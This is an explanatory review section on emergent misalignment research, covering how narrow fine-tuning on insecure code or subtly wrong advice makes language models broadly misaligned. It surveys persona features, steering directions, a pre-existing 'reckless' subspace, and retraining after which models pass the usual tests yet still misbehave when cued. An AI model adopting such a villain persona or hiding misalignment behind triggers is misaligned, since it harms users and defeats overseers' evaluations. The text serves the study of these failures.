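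Later work weakened the evidence from the educational control. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after the educational training, but only on questions that resembled the training requests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the harmless reason did not reduce misalignment in a smaller open model. The misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% after the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

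### How general the effect is

Wrong answers in other subjects can have the same effect as flawed code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects other than coding, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

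Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the original result in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, only two became misaligned both times. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. The effect also appeared late in training. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the narrow skill by the last checkpoint before their behaviour on other subjects got significantly worse.

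Size is not the only factor, however. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four became misaligned, at rates between 17% and 35%. These results probably differ from Schreiber and Goldstein's partly because of the training examples and partly because of the tests, since Schreiber and Goldstein had the models complete unfinished sentences and Vetter and colleagues used Betley's eight questions.

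Misalignment rates also depend on how the answers are scored, which is usually done by another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a small model on unpopular tastes in art and music, which are odd but harmless, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken on a bad character.

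### Why a lesson about code might spread

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by what the model learned in pretraining. A model trained on text featuring many villains, cheats and satirists may have formed general patterns of how such characters behave. These patterns would be schemas of character. Fine-tuning on flawed code can reduce the model's training error by strengthening the pattern for a careless or malicious character, because such a character is more likely to write flawed code. But the same pattern also influences answers about medicine, money and politics.

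A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the tendency to give a bad answer about code is 3g + c, where g is the activity of a general pattern of bad character and c is the activity of a pattern for bad code only. Backpropagation changes each activity in proportion to its weight, which is 3 for g and 1 for c. To raise the tendency by 1, it therefore raises g by 0.3 and c by 0.1, so g contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the increase. The pattern c is inactive on a medical question, but the tendency to give a bad answer still rises by 0.9 because of g. If both weights had been 1, it would have risen by only 0.5.

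If this explanation is right, researchers should be able to find the pattern in a model before the narrow training, and activating it there should produce the same behaviour.

Another explanation is that a general solution is simpler to learn than a narrow one. In the example, g alone could supply the whole increase by rising by a third, while c alone would have to rise by 1. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models reach general misalignment more efficiently and more stably than narrow misalignment. If so, ordinary training should rarely find the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. No run learned the advice equally well while behaving much better on other subjects. They tested only one model and one set of advice, and their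 schedules may all have led to the same solution. This explanation is compatible with the first, since a strong existing pattern is one reason the general solution might be simple.

The main alternative to the view that fine-tuning strengthens an existing schema is that it forms a new pattern. If so, the original model should contain nothing that produces the behaviour, and different training examples might well form different patterns.

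Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning only weakens the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so lost safety training can't be the main cause in that model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, which fits this explanation. But a well-behaved model also has more room to get worse, and some models may change more under any fine-tuning.

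### Villains and sarcasm in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a separate network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen here from a list of 2.1 million. Each direction is called a feature, and a researcher can often work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most. They trained the autoencoder on activity produced by pretraining text, so its features were not tailored to the misaligned models.

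The researchers ran the models on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same features from the misaligned models improved the models' behavior.

The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added this feature, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. How much more active the feature became also separated all their misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

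Vetter and colleagues repeated this kind of search in four open models, choosing 126 features that looked relevant. About one in five produced misaligned answers when added to a well-behaved model:

| Model | Highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning | Highest rate from adding one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
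| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

These are the best results among strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. As a control, Vetter and colleagues added random features from the set that fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened most. They reported this control for every model except Gemma 3. The average best rate was at most 0.2% for random features, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The effect is therefore not a general result of perturbing a model.

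These features affect the models' behavior, but they don't amount to a single schema for bad character. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. In Gemma 2, one feature made the model boast of world domination and another made it lecture about how men and women should behave. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of faults, which no single feature reproduced.

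Features unrelated to villains can also restore good behaviour. Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature in Llama that is active when a model describes itself as an assistant, and misalignment after the medical training fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing a misaligned 70-billion-weight model towards honesty lowered its misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. So when steering reduces misalignment, the bad pattern may still be there, outweighed by the push towards good behaviour.

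The link to pretraining is less certain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages made the models incoherent rather than misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same pages produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%. The rate for the same model was 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random pages. Both the content and its form therefore matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining differed in what it said about AI, and narrow fine-tuning made all four misaligned. If the bad characters come from pretraining, they probably don't come mainly from stories about AI, and stories about human villains may be enough.

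### Directions from averages

Researchers can also find a direction for a character trait by comparing averages. Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic called such directions persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It averages the model's activity under instructions to show the trait, does the same under instructions to show its opposite, and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers can then watch for shifts along this direction or subtract it to suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along these vectors, and offered this as an explanation for emergent misalignment.

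The timing and method of such a correction matter. Nadaf describes a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who pushed a model away from a persona direction during the narrow training instead of afterwards. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, whereas a random push of the same size lowered it. They suggest that the training compensated for the push. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

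Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in an already misaligned model by subtracting its average activity on good answers from its average activity on bad ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from models with different training made them less misaligned. The directions found after training on medical, financial and sports advice were similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. This is what one would expect if the different training sets strengthened the same existing pattern.

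The similarity does not extend to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions in Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-weight model. The medical and financial directions had a cosine of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly at right angles (−0.04). In another model, even rewriting the same medical advice as code gave a rather different direction (cosine 0.46).

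They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The comparison did not include removing a random direction, so the rise might reflect general disruption. But the experiment does show that no single direction controls misalignment in every misaligned model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also points out that models with similar directions may still produce them in different ways.

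Li and colleagues also showed that the effect fades with distance from the training examples. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's activity was from its average activity on the training requests. That average is a prototype of the requests. Across 12 combinations of models and training examples, the correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. (For the advice sets, open-ended questions also tended to lie closer to the average, which may explain part of the correlation. This was not a problem for the code examples.)

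From this they argue that the models have not taken on a general evil persona. When they instructed four original models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08, but the models differed widely. The correlation was +0.69 in one model and −0.66 in Olmo, where it was almost the same as after fine-tuning. Their results count against a persona that switches on completely for every question, but they don't rule out an existing schema that fine-tuning makes easier to elicit, since a schema can also respond more strongly to some inputs than to others.

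### A direction found before the narrow training

To distinguish an existing pattern from a new one, Nadaf looked for the pattern first. He gave a 14-billion-weight Qwen model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Only the instruction differed, so any difference in activity came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, he found the four directions that best captured this difference. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped by an average of 0.51 between subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

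He fixed the shared subspace before any narrow training and then used it in several experiments:

| Change to the model | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Narrow training alone | 27.7% |
| Narrow training with the subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Narrow training with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No narrow training, subspace added at increasing strengths | from 0.0% up to 45.4% |

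At least 98% of the answers remained coherent when Nadaf added the subspace, and adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. The original model therefore already contained a pattern that could produce broad misalignment, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to create one. The pattern didn't necessarily come from pretraining, because the model's developers had already fine-tuned it as an assistant.

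The evidence that narrow training depends on this pattern is weaker. When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the model also failed to learn the bad advice in the subject it was training on, and his score for this fell from 0.90 to zero. If the model didn't learn the bad advice, it had none to generalize to other subjects. He notes that the score relies on the same ratings as the misalignment rate, so the two results are not independent. The random subspace used for comparison may also have carried less of the model's activity.

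Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, with a margin of error from 17% to 52%. Some of the behaviour may not depend on the subspace, or removing it after training may be less effective than removing it throughout. Editing the weights, which can remove a prototype from a Hopfield network, worked even less well here. Nadaf estimated that the persona pattern contributed only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting this estimated contribution did not reduce misalignment. Some other method may be able to separate the pattern in the weights, but nobody has found one for this model.

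### Does good training undo the bad?

Fine-tuning on a few more examples can restore good behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on fewer than 150 correct examples of either secure code or health advice. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1% with the secure code and 0.5% with the health advice. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The general misaligned character and the narrow habit of writing insecure code are therefore at least partly separable, since the health advice suppressed the first more than the second.

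The speed of such reversals may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models also seemed to recover almost at once, largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the experimenters matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again. Wang and colleagues' result needs to be checked with answers of matched length.

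A recovered model may also continue to show the bad character in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests but still give misaligned answers when a question contained cues from the programming examples.

Mixing the good and bad examples together had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer the same questions in a format that resembled the code examples. Wang and colleagues had seen a hint of this inside the model, where the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

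In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were dangerous only if they contained fish. The model behaved normally on general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. It had learned to associate fish with a bad character as well as with bad recipes, much as the 1985 memory network associated Rover's oddity with his name. The good examples about other food did not weaken that association.
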